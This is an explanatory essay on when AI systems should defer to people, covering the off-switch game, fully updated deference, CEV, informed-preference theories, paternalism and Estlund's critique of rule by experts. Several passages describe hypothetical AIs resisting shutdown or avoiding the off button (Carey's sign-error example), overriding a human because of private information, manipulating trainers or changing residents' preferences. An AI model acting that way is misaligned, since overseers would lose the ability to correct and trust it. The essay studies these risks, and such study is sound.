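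That protection depends on whether the machine's model includes the things that can matter to people. Suppose the town's AI describes every house by its safety, price and drive to work, but not by its distance from family graves. If a resident orders it to find her a house by the river because her family is buried there, it can explain the order only as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a machine whose model leaves out something people care about disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than one that always follows orders. A machine whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than a purely obedient one. They conclude that designers should include too many possible human concerns rather than too few.

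They also offer a way to detect the problem. The machine obeys the first ten orders whatever they are, and checks whether it can find plausible preferences that would make each order sensible. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when the model left something out and did not worsen them in the long run when it didn't. The test suits the resident with the graves fairly well, because an order that looks senseless might have a reason the machine doesn't know about.

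Milli and colleagues would like machines to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but they think machines should err on the side of obedience for now.

### What happens when the machine has little left to learn

If the machine defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection under the name "fully updated deference". People might hope a machine would let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. LessWrong's entry on *updated deference* points out that the machine could do better by watching people until it knew this too, after which it would have no reason to defer.

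The resident's move shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that after watching her for a year, the assistant is 99% sure she would be glad to go. Booking the move without asking is now worth 9.7, and asking her would be worth 9.9 if her judgment were perfect. If she errs with probability p, asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, so it is better than booking only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. When the assistant was 80% sure, asking was better even if she erred almost a third of the time.

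Russell says the machine may never become completely certain, but it doesn't need to, because once it is 99% certain, almost nobody is reliable enough to be worth consulting.

People want an off switch mainly for the cases in which the machine is confident and wrong, even if an assistant that really does know what its user wants arguably serves her better by not asking. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the dispute by imagining an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, so it would have a reason to consult people about that, but it would never ask whether they wanted paperclips. Once it has found out the colour, it won't defer at all.

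A related forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, argues that even a badly misaligned machine would have reason to learn what people value, since the knowledge is useful for other purposes. Getting a machine to learn human preferences may therefore be much easier than getting it to care about them.

A better reply is that some people want to make their own decisions, and a machine that had learned everything about the resident would know whether she does. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure about the move and the resident errs 10% of the time. Asking her is then worth about 8.9, and acting without asking is worth 9.7. If she values deciding for herself at more than the difference, about 0.8, the assistant should still ask, however much it knows.

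*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about shutdown requests. A person who asks a machine to shut down gives it evidence about what will happen if it carries on, and also expresses a preference. The paper argues that a machine which cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying the request and avoiding it. This makes its deference more durable, because it still has a reason to comply when it has nothing left to learn. The paper recognises that this doesn't help with a machine that has misunderstood human preferences or doesn't care about them.

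Other researchers doubt that uncertainty about human preferences is enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the machine can block its own shutdown, cause it, or defer to the human. As its title says, it also requires incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, which can rank one thing above any amount of another. A machine with such utilities could in principle put obeying a shutdown command above anything it might gain by ignoring it. *The Oversight Game* examines when people should apply oversight if they can give only a limited amount, and it doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

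### Mistakes that feedback can't correct

Fully updated deference worries people even when the machine has learned correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at machines with an error in their code. ("CIRL", for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

His machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine calculates the −50 as +54. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. Since no action is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever orders she gives.

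Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help. The faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54 and shutting down is worth 0, so it carries on regardless of her orders or its estimate of what she wants. The sign error is Carey's worked example, and he says a wrong prior (the probabilities the machine starts with) could cause the same problem.

Carey next hard-codes the machine to shut down when told. The human can then order the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. This works until the machine finds a way to avoid situations in which she can press the button. Carey tries giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly offsets what it would lose is no better, because the result then depends on whether avoiding the button happens to leave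 the machine slightly worse or better off.

He concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check on its own and that the machine has no incentive to disable. He thinks designers could probably describe such a system within Russell's framework, so his objection is to relying on the machine's uncertainty for safety.

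More recent work suggests that how a machine interprets people also matters. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If she wants to make an L, she can put the next block on top or at the side, and the robot will complete the shape. To make the other shape, she has to put it at the side.

If the robot treats her moves as those of somebody working alone, it learns very little from a block at the side. Suppose it starts 75% sure that she wants the L. A block at the side lowers its confidence only to 60%, so it finishes the L. It would also finish the L after a block on top. Whenever the robot starts more than two thirds sure of the L, no move will get her the other shape, even if the robot assumes she acts perfectly.

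The robot can solve this by assuming that she may be trying to tell it something. Someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, since that fits only the L, so a block at the side must mean she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of assistance games this lets her convey any goal in a single move, whatever the robot believed beforehand. This is real progress on one kind of wrong prior, but it wouldn't help if the shape she wanted wasn't among the possibilities the robot considers, and it doesn't fix Carey's sign error.

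### When the machine knows something its owner doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. But an AI system might be worth consulting because it knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine with private information sometimes does better by bypassing the human, even if she reasons perfectly and both want exactly the same thing.

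In their example, someone asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern code, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

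If the AI always waits for permission, she has to decide whether to run the code without knowing its type. With version 1.0, she would lose 1 on average by running it, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she would gain 2, so she agrees. Overall, the arrangement is worth 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. This arrangement is worth 7/4. It sometimes gives a bad result, since legacy code fails on version 2.0, but the AI gains more on version 1.0 than it loses on version 2.0. No other arrangement does as well if the AI and the human can't communicate.

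Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the AI defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask her, but if she can see the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking. Her better information makes new combinations of actions possible, and the best of these involves less asking.

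Despite these results, a machine can be useful without overruling people if it can tell them what it has observed. In the example, the AI could tell her which type of code it has. She would then run legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuse the other two combinations. That is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is more than the AI can achieve by overruling her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it defers every time.

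This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine is useful only if it overrides people's preferences, at least where the disagreement is about facts. The machine in the example is useful because of the information it has, and it is most useful when it gives her that information and lets her decide. The satnav that reports the overturned lorry is useful in the same way.

The theorem makes communication easier than it is in real conversations by assuming that messages take no time or effort and that the human understands them perfectly. A flood system might draw on readings from thousands of sensors that no resident could interpret, and Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel at all. The resident also has to believe what the system tells her. Experiments have to measure how often people make mistakes with machine advice.

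The theorem also shows the reverse, that if the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is a best arrangement in which it never defers to her. In the file example, she could tell the machine that she has version 1.0 and leave the rest to it, which would also be worth 2. The model counts only the result, so we can't use it to determine who ought to decide.

These models also don't address the point Bentham's Bulldog makes about wild animals. They define success as satisfying human preferences, so a machine in them could not do better by discovering that a final preference was morally wrong. Anyone who thinks preferences are the wrong target will object to that definition of success.

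### More than one human

The off-switch game has one human with one set of preferences, but in the flood-plain town 6,500 people want to stay and 3,500 don't. If the council asks the AI whether to build a levee, there is no single value of U for it to be uncertain about. If one resident pressed the off switch, the result might be good for her and terrible for her neighbour. Russell lists the problem of acting for many people among the open ones. His three principles don't settle how a machine should compare one person's loss with another's gain, or what it should do about people who want others to suffer.

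Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. One resident may stay in her house because she wrongly thinks the river is safe, while another knows the risk but can't bear to leave the graves. A machine that only watches them can't distinguish these reasons. It could learn a lot about what they want by telling both of them the true risk and seeing who prepares to leave, and the advice would also help the residents.

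Russell also leaves open another difficulty. People's preferences change, and changing them might be easier for a machine than satisfying them. For example, protecting a town on a flood plain is expensive, so an AI might spend several years persuading the residents, through friendly conversation, that they had never much liked the river, and then move them to the hill with their full agreement.

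## The case for acting on what people would want if they knew more

An AI that spends years talking the residents out of loving the river satisfies the preferences they end up with only because it chose those preferences for them. Most people would call that cheating. One explanation is that learning the truth and thinking clearly about it would never have changed the residents' minds this way. On this view, people's informed preferences are what matter. An AI that served those could go against what people say they want today while appealing only to their own values.

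### An adviser who is you, with the gaps filled in

A man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water wouldn't want to if he knew it held bleach. This suggests that something is good for him if he would want it once he was fully informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article that crazy88 co-wrote, explains why this isn't quite right. Someone who wants to see a film ought to look up when it starts, but his fully informed self wouldn't want to look it up because he already knows the time.

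The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. In *Moral Realism*, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he starts with an actual person, A, and describes A+, a version of him with unlimited powers of imagination, full knowledge of his own psychology and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. A+ already knows when the film starts, but he wants A to look it up.

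Michael Smith used a similar adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to explain reasons for action. On his account, you have a reason to do what your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances. Smith also thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Railton's theory of a person's good doesn't require this convergence, so a resident who loves the river and a neighbour who doesn't could receive opposite advice and both be well advised. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says the earlier book wrongly explained what makes it possible to criticise someone's desires for things for their own sake, and he now looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency.

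Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* a common complaint about these theories, that people could hardly know what their A+, the idealised version of themselves, would want. A powerful AI seems to remove this difficulty, because it might know how the river behaves, a resident's finances and medical history, and what became of thousands of similar families who moved.

But the AI isn't her A+. It can only predict what her A+ would say, and it could get this wrong even if Railton's theory is right. (A+ also has no manufacturer.)

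A comment below the LessWrong article describes how a machine might make the prediction. It builds a model of how the man makes decisions, separates what he values from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model first predicts that he will reach for the bleach, then, with the corrected beliefs, that he will ask for water. This works because his thirst doesn't depend on his mistake. A model of the woman who wants her house partly for safety and partly for her mother's memory may be much harder to edit.

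### From one person to humanity

Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version of this idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition.

Box B is an easy case because knowing where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how to program one. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the two Freds "distance". At a short distance, today's Fred would readily agree with the educated Fred's conclusion if someone explained it to him. At a medium distance, he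 would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It includes people's wishes about their own desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

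The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky would count the strength and clarity of a preference as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wants the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if people's incomprehensibly distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

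Suppose that 5,000 of the 6,500 residents who want to stay are mistaken about the flood risk, and the other 1,500 understand it but are strongly attached to the place. If the 5,000 would choose to leave once they knew the truth, the town's extrapolated vote is 8,500 to 1,500 for moving. Because the 1,500 feel strongly and aren't confused, a machine following Yudkowsky's rules could probably justify stopping new building on the flood plain much more easily than emptying the town.

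The 1,500 shouldn't rely on this. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky treats these rules only as features of a pleasant future that humanity might choose, because a compromise built in at the start could be very hard to remove. The initial program is supposed to find out what system humanity wants and then replace itself. If extrapolated humanity doesn't want to live under its extrapolated wishes, the program shuts down.

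Yudkowsky says the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no extra votes. He also admits that their starting definition of volition matters a lot, because different reasonable definitions might lead to different final ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm nevertheless recommended this family of theories to AI designers in 2012, because they thought human values were too complex for anyone to write down directly.

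### Can one person hold all the experiences?

David Sobel, one of the main critics of these theories, calls the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To advise a resident, her A+ has to compare thirty years by the river with thirty years on the hill. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. Her A+ could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a contented life by the river after living other lives may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her A+ mad.

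Connie Rosati raises a related problem in a 1995 article. Norlin (1995), reviewing it, contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but either life would shape the feelings you use to judge it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

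Even if a better-informed version of a person could exist to advise them, the person might not care what it thinks. A tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends, but she may lack that empathy and so not care about the advice. Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If an imaginary version of you loves chocolate and you hate it, you have no reason to order the chocolate pie.

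Richard Brandt's similar theory requires people to represent the relevant facts to themselves vividly. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same fact can move people differently depending on how they picture it. A resident might decide to stay after seeing a 45% flood risk on a chart, but to leave after watching a film of water coming up her stairs. Both represent the risk accurately, so requiring her to be "fully informed" doesn't settle which one the AI should use, and the AI's choice would partly determine what she wants.

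Sobel's "too many voices" objection also points to conflicting answers. The resident's informed self at thirty might want to leave, while her informed self at seventy might want to stay. His last objection is that an idealised person might find the real person's life so limited that she would think the real person better off dead, much as people sometimes judge their own lives after a brain injury by comparison with what they have lost. Railton could reply that the idealised person has to say what she would want in the real person's position, but she may not be able to stop making the comparison.

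Some of these objections have decent replies. Norlin suggests limiting full information to what a person is capable of knowing, which keeps the adviser closer to her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to another part of Rosati's argument, that people may hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. He counts those ideals among a person's motives, so her adviser would take account of the woman she hopes to become. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that such an adviser remains closely tied to the psychology of the actual person. This helps with the worry that the adviser speaks for a stranger, but it also means the adviser may inherit the person's worst values.

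In their article, crazy88 and a co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the resident, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. Suppose six of ten versions want to stay by the river and four want to leave. The four care much more about safety than the six care about the address, so all ten agree on a house on the hill, with regular visits to the river and a place in the family plot.

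When ten versions of a person decide together, no single version has to live every life, and they have a way to settle their disagreements. But none of the ten can compare her own life with all the others, and someone has to choose which versions take part. Choosing them at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible versions would be insane, according to the article.

The article defends the parliament as a way to estimate what is good for someone. Railton needs a definition that gives the right answer in every case, while an AI might need only a good estimate. That is reasonable for advice, because the resident can ignore her parliament if it is wrong about the hill. But an estimate that depends on which ten versions voted, and on whether they saw the chart or the film, is a much weaker basis for taking her house away.

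Philosophers also disagree about why informed preferences should count for more than the ones people have. David Enoch compares idealising a person to changing the battery in a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that people who idealise desires are either tracking some independent fact about what is good or have no good reason to idealise. He makes an exception for theories that openly revise our ordinary ideas about value.

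Sobel criticised full-information accounts but later defended informed desires. He argues that information tells people what an option would be like, so it makes their desires more truly about that option. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream you like best can have you cleanse your palate between flavours without assuming that any flavour is the right answer.

This seems right for ice cream, and for the mistaken residents, who want a safe town and don't have one. It is harder to apply to the attached residents, who know about the 45% risk but have never lived on the hill, so they don't know what waking up there after five years would be like. If "informed" includes knowing this, the AI can always say that their preference for the river isn't informed yet.

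### The man on the unsafe bridge

Philosophers of paternalism have long argued about how much someone needs to know before others must leave a decision to her. The debate goes back to John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, someone may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If falling is only a risk, and the man knows this and wants to take it, others may warn him but shouldn't stop him.

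Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist would interfere with someone's risky choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because he doesn't know an important fact, or temporarily, to find out whether it is involuntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes interfere even when the person knows what he is doing. Soft paternalism also differs from weak paternalism. A weak paternalist might force a driver to wear a seat belt if he wants to be safe and knows that belts save lives, but can't be bothered to put one on. A soft paternalist has to leave him alone unless his laziness somehow makes the choice involuntary.

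Like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, the mistaken residents are unaware of a danger, but theirs is less immediate. The chance of a ruinous flood is 1 in 50 a year, so the chance of one during three months of explaining the forecast is about half of one percent. Mill's exception applies only when there is no time for a warning, and here there is plenty. Soft paternalism therefore supports telling the residents, and perhaps pausing the sale of riverside houses until buyers have seen the figures. It might support dragging people out on the night of the flood if they were asleep and didn't know the water was rising.

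The attached residents know the risk and accept it. A soft paternalist has to let them stay, and moving them for their own good would be hard paternalism. (Moving them to protect their children or the rescue crews wouldn't be paternalism, because the reason would be someone else's safety.)

Residents who have heard the forecast and think it is wrong are the hardest case. Their belief is false, so their choice might still be involuntary. But if disbelieving the AI always makes a choice involuntary, nobody's disagreement with it can ever count.

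Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree with, because they are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit to CEV, because he thinks humans and superintelligent machines need different precautions. He has a point, since a machine might predict much better than a friend and needn't share people's evolved taste for running each other's lives. But Fred is even less likely to catch a machine's mistake than a friend's. For the attached residents, it would be safer to treat an adult who understands the main risks as informed enough to decide, even if her A+ would know much more.

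### Reflection that a clever machine could spoil

A machine could also tamper with the process by which people become better informed. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, examines this in *Legitimate Deliberation*. By "legitimacy" he means mainly the quality of reasoning that deserves trust, although he deliberately borrows the word's political overtones. He starts with a simpler idea, endorsement. A resident endorses the AI's opinion about the flood, F, if learning that the AI gives it probability p would lead her to expect to adopt p herself. In symbols,

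P(F | the AI's probability for F is p) = p,

where P stands for the resident's own probabilities.

People don't always endorse even their own future opinions. Demski wouldn't trust his memory a year from now of what he had for lunch yesterday, and nobody should defer to a future self who is drunk.

Demski thinks an AI that looks for whatever people would endorse most would go wrong, because that option probably exploits some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. Suppose the AI can choose from 1,000 messages to the residents. Most are honest, and the best of these would persuade 90% of the residents. Ten play on a fear of drowning and would persuade 99%. An AI that maximises endorsement would always send one of those ten. Demski mentions "quantilizing" as a partial remedy, which here could mean choosing at random from the 100 most persuasive messages. The AI would then send a manipulative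 one only 10% of the time.

Demski applies the same reasoning to an AI still in training. Suppose the AI fully endorses the opinions it will hold after future training. If it expects its trainers to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. In a narrow sense this solves the problem of fully updated deference, because the AI has a reason to comply before anyone gives the order. But the AI would also endorse manipulating its trainers if the manipulation could make them approve of it. Demski therefore wants the AI to discount any feedback it would get by manipulating people or seizing control of the training process.

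This improves on CEV's instruction to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated" because it puts some limits on which routes to a new opinion are acceptable. It still needs an account of manipulation, and Demski offers a long list of possible signs of good reasoning instead of a definition. He admits that ruling out many kinds of manipulation while missing some could be catastrophic. One commenter adds that people have conflicting ideas of legitimate reasoning, and that these could lead to outcomes that supporters of the other ideas would dislike. Another thinks legitimacy is part of CEV.

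*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* is stricter about who does the reasoning. It argues that nobody can rewrite a person's thinking and still attribute the result to her, just as a computer can't alter a step of a program and still be running that program. Real people are easily influenced, so the essay considers all the possible histories of a person's life and keeps those in which nothing rewrites her, including some with no superintelligent machines or skilled con artists. Her legitimate decisions are the ones she works out in these histories. A superintelligence can't work them out for her, because too much help would make them somebody else's decisions.

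The resident may never do this work in her actual life, because the essay allows the histories to exist only in the AI's imagination. This protects the decision from outside influence, but she might come home to find a removal van outside and learn that she had thought the move through only in a history the AI imagined. The essay may have shown whose values the decision expresses, but she could still reasonably complain that nobody asked her. A commenter also worries that people will defer to AI and never develop the skills they need to decide for themselves.

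### Advisers that start from what you say you value

Some philosophers have proposed machines that would stay much closer to the user's own values. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes one such proposal, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's artificial moral adviser. The user states her values, and the AI works out what they imply for a particular decision, using far more information than she could. If she says she values both family tradition and her children's safety, it might tell her that staying in the riverside house preserves the tradition but puts her children in serious danger. It wouldn't tell her that tradition is worthless. It also wouldn't discover that she is wrong about animals unless her other values already implied it, so it can't do what Bentham's Bulldog wants from a morally reflective AI.

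An AI adviser could make people worse at moral reasoning. Erler and Müller don't object to someone leaving his pension investments to a trusted adviser so that he can spend his time on other things. They are more troubled by a person who makes weighty moral choices on a machine's advice and can only repeat the machine's reasons when asked to justify them. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead propose a Socratic assistant, which questions the user and leaves her to reach her own conclusion. This fits the idea that a decision is yours only if you worked it out, but it would be slow in an emergency such as a flood. Erler and Müller add that an adviser that recommends answers needn't weaken users' judgement if they examine its reasons and sometimes reject its advice. They also warn that a company might program its adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company.

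*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target. A ranking of options leaves out why people rank them that way, and some values may not fit on a single scale. The woman in the riverside house may have no fixed rate at which she would trade safety for her mother's memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Similarly, a good doctor follows the norms of medicine, such as letting competent patients refuse treatment, rather than computing what each patient's A+ would want.

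AI companies already write standards of this kind, although not everyone affected has negotiated them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is an informed-preference test. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, it says Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

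The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec refer more to the user's own goals. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic's wording gives the model more room to judge for itself what is good for the user, but both documents come close to soft paternalism. If a resident asked either company's model for help buying a house by the river, it should clearly warn her about the flood and then, if she still wanted the house, help her buy it.

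These rules work best when the person asking for advice is the one it will affect. If the town council asks for a plan to clear the flood plain, the council is the user, and the 6,500 residents who want to stay may not be in the conversation.

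## The case that better judgement gives no right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that people commit the expert/boss fallacy when they conclude that someone has a right to rule because she knows best. Even if the AI that drew up the council's plan for clearing the flood plain is right about the river, and right that most families would be happier on the hill, Estlund would still ask, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Anyone who accepts his argument can consult an AI about everything and still want it to remain an adviser, however good it becomes.

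### Being right and being boss

Estlund admits that democracy looks odd at first. Nobody would put a life-or-death medical decision to a vote, since few people know medicine. But a surgeon who knows that you need an operation still has to ask you first, because her right to operate comes mainly from your consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its right to rule must come from something else, and it is tempting to think that it comes from expertise.

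Estlund's objection to rule by experts holds even if political questions have right answers and some people know them better than others. Suppose one religion is true and its followers know what God wants the law to be. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could rightfully rule everyone who honestly doubts them. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund adds that if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were correct. The argument for rule by those who know best is no stronger when he replaces "Catholics" with "economists", and it would be no stronger for a superintelligent AI.

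Estlund thinks a claim to know best supports a right to rule only if that claim is acceptable from every qualified point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. But many mistaken views do qualify. Even if the pope knows God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt that he does, so nobody may coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

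If the AI has forecast floods accurately on hundreds of rivers, a resident of the flood-plain town would need a good reason to reject its forecast for the town's river. But a resident who thinks it underrates what she owes to her family's graves is neither crazy nor vicious, even if she is wrong, so her objection would count under this test. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know politics and those who don't would pass the test.

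Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. This second complaint has some force, because Estlund mostly doesn't specify which views are disqualified, and someone who wanted to justify democracy could easily choose them to get that result.

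The complaint about numbers is weaker, because Estlund doesn't think a majority has a right to rule just because it is larger. He doesn't rely on fairness alone either, since flipping a coin between two policies is fair and much cheaper than an election, but nobody would accept it. People want a procedure with some tendency to find good answers. Estlund's model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials do better than chance at identifying the guilty. He thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason. More accurate procedures may exist, but he thinks democracy is the most accurate one that every qualified point of view can accept.

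It isn't obvious that voters do better than chance. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 10,000 voters independently had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem, because voters often make the same mistake. Most of the 6,500 residents who want to stay have the same wrong idea about the river, so the town does worse than chance on this question. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, hopes instead that discussion will make voters more accurate. If he is right, an AI that corrects the residents' figures before they vote makes their decision more binding by making the procedure more accurate.

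### Taking votes from the ignorant

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. As Rost summarises his view, voters have shown themselves incompetent enough to justify restricting political participation. Such restrictions needn't put any expert in charge. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that a system escapes Estlund's test if it reduces the power of the ignorant instead of raising the power of experts. It also claims that real democracies do no better than a coin flip at choosing correct policies.

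Suppose the town lets people vote on the move only if they pass a quiz about the river. If the 5,000 mistaken residents fail and everyone else passes, a vote of 6,500 to 3,500 for staying becomes a vote of 3,500 to 1,500 for leaving. The quiz covers only facts, so it looks fairer than giving engineers extra votes. But someone has to choose the questions, and a quiz about who is buried in the riverside graveyard would exclude different people. Estlund also points out that parents do badly on questionnaires about raising healthy, educated children but may still make good decisions. The town could instead tell the 5,000 the true risk and let them vote.

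Estlund also worries that expertise may come with harmful traits. Educated voters, for example, might share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. Caplan's research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replies that there may be other factors nobody has thought of yet. A citizen can reasonably suspect such a bias even if it doesn't exist.

This argument changes a little if the whole town follows an AI, because no resident then ranks above another and nobody has to accept that their neighbours are better judges. But people have at least as much reason to suspect an AI of hidden biases as they have to suspect economists, since a company chose how to train it.

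Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends Estlund's worry to public decisions that depend on algorithms. People may adopt the algorithms because the answers are more reliably right, and then lose the ability to understand the decisions or take part in them. Letting an official override the system doesn't help much if it relies on factors too complex for her to follow. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties and rights, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties. But a council that decides to follow a flood program still has duties to the residents, even if the program has none.

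*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't ruled out every form of rule by the knowledgeable. But it gives another reason why expertise needn't bring authority: the available options may depend on who decides. Residents who chose the hill themselves might help each other move and share the cost of a new school. If soldiers forced them to move, they might refuse to do either. The town's second-best plan could therefore turn out better than the AI's best one.

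### A kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it.

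For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but can take it away at any time. A democratic government interferes with its citizens all the time, but they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it.

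Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only to serve people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. He admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to hurt anyone is a harder case, which pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits. But he thinks people would still be at its mercy if it could hurt them whenever it wanted to. To leave them free, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

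This seems too strict. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of domination, and would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. By that standard, a real guarantee of good behaviour would matter a lot, although he has other objections to unaccountable power.

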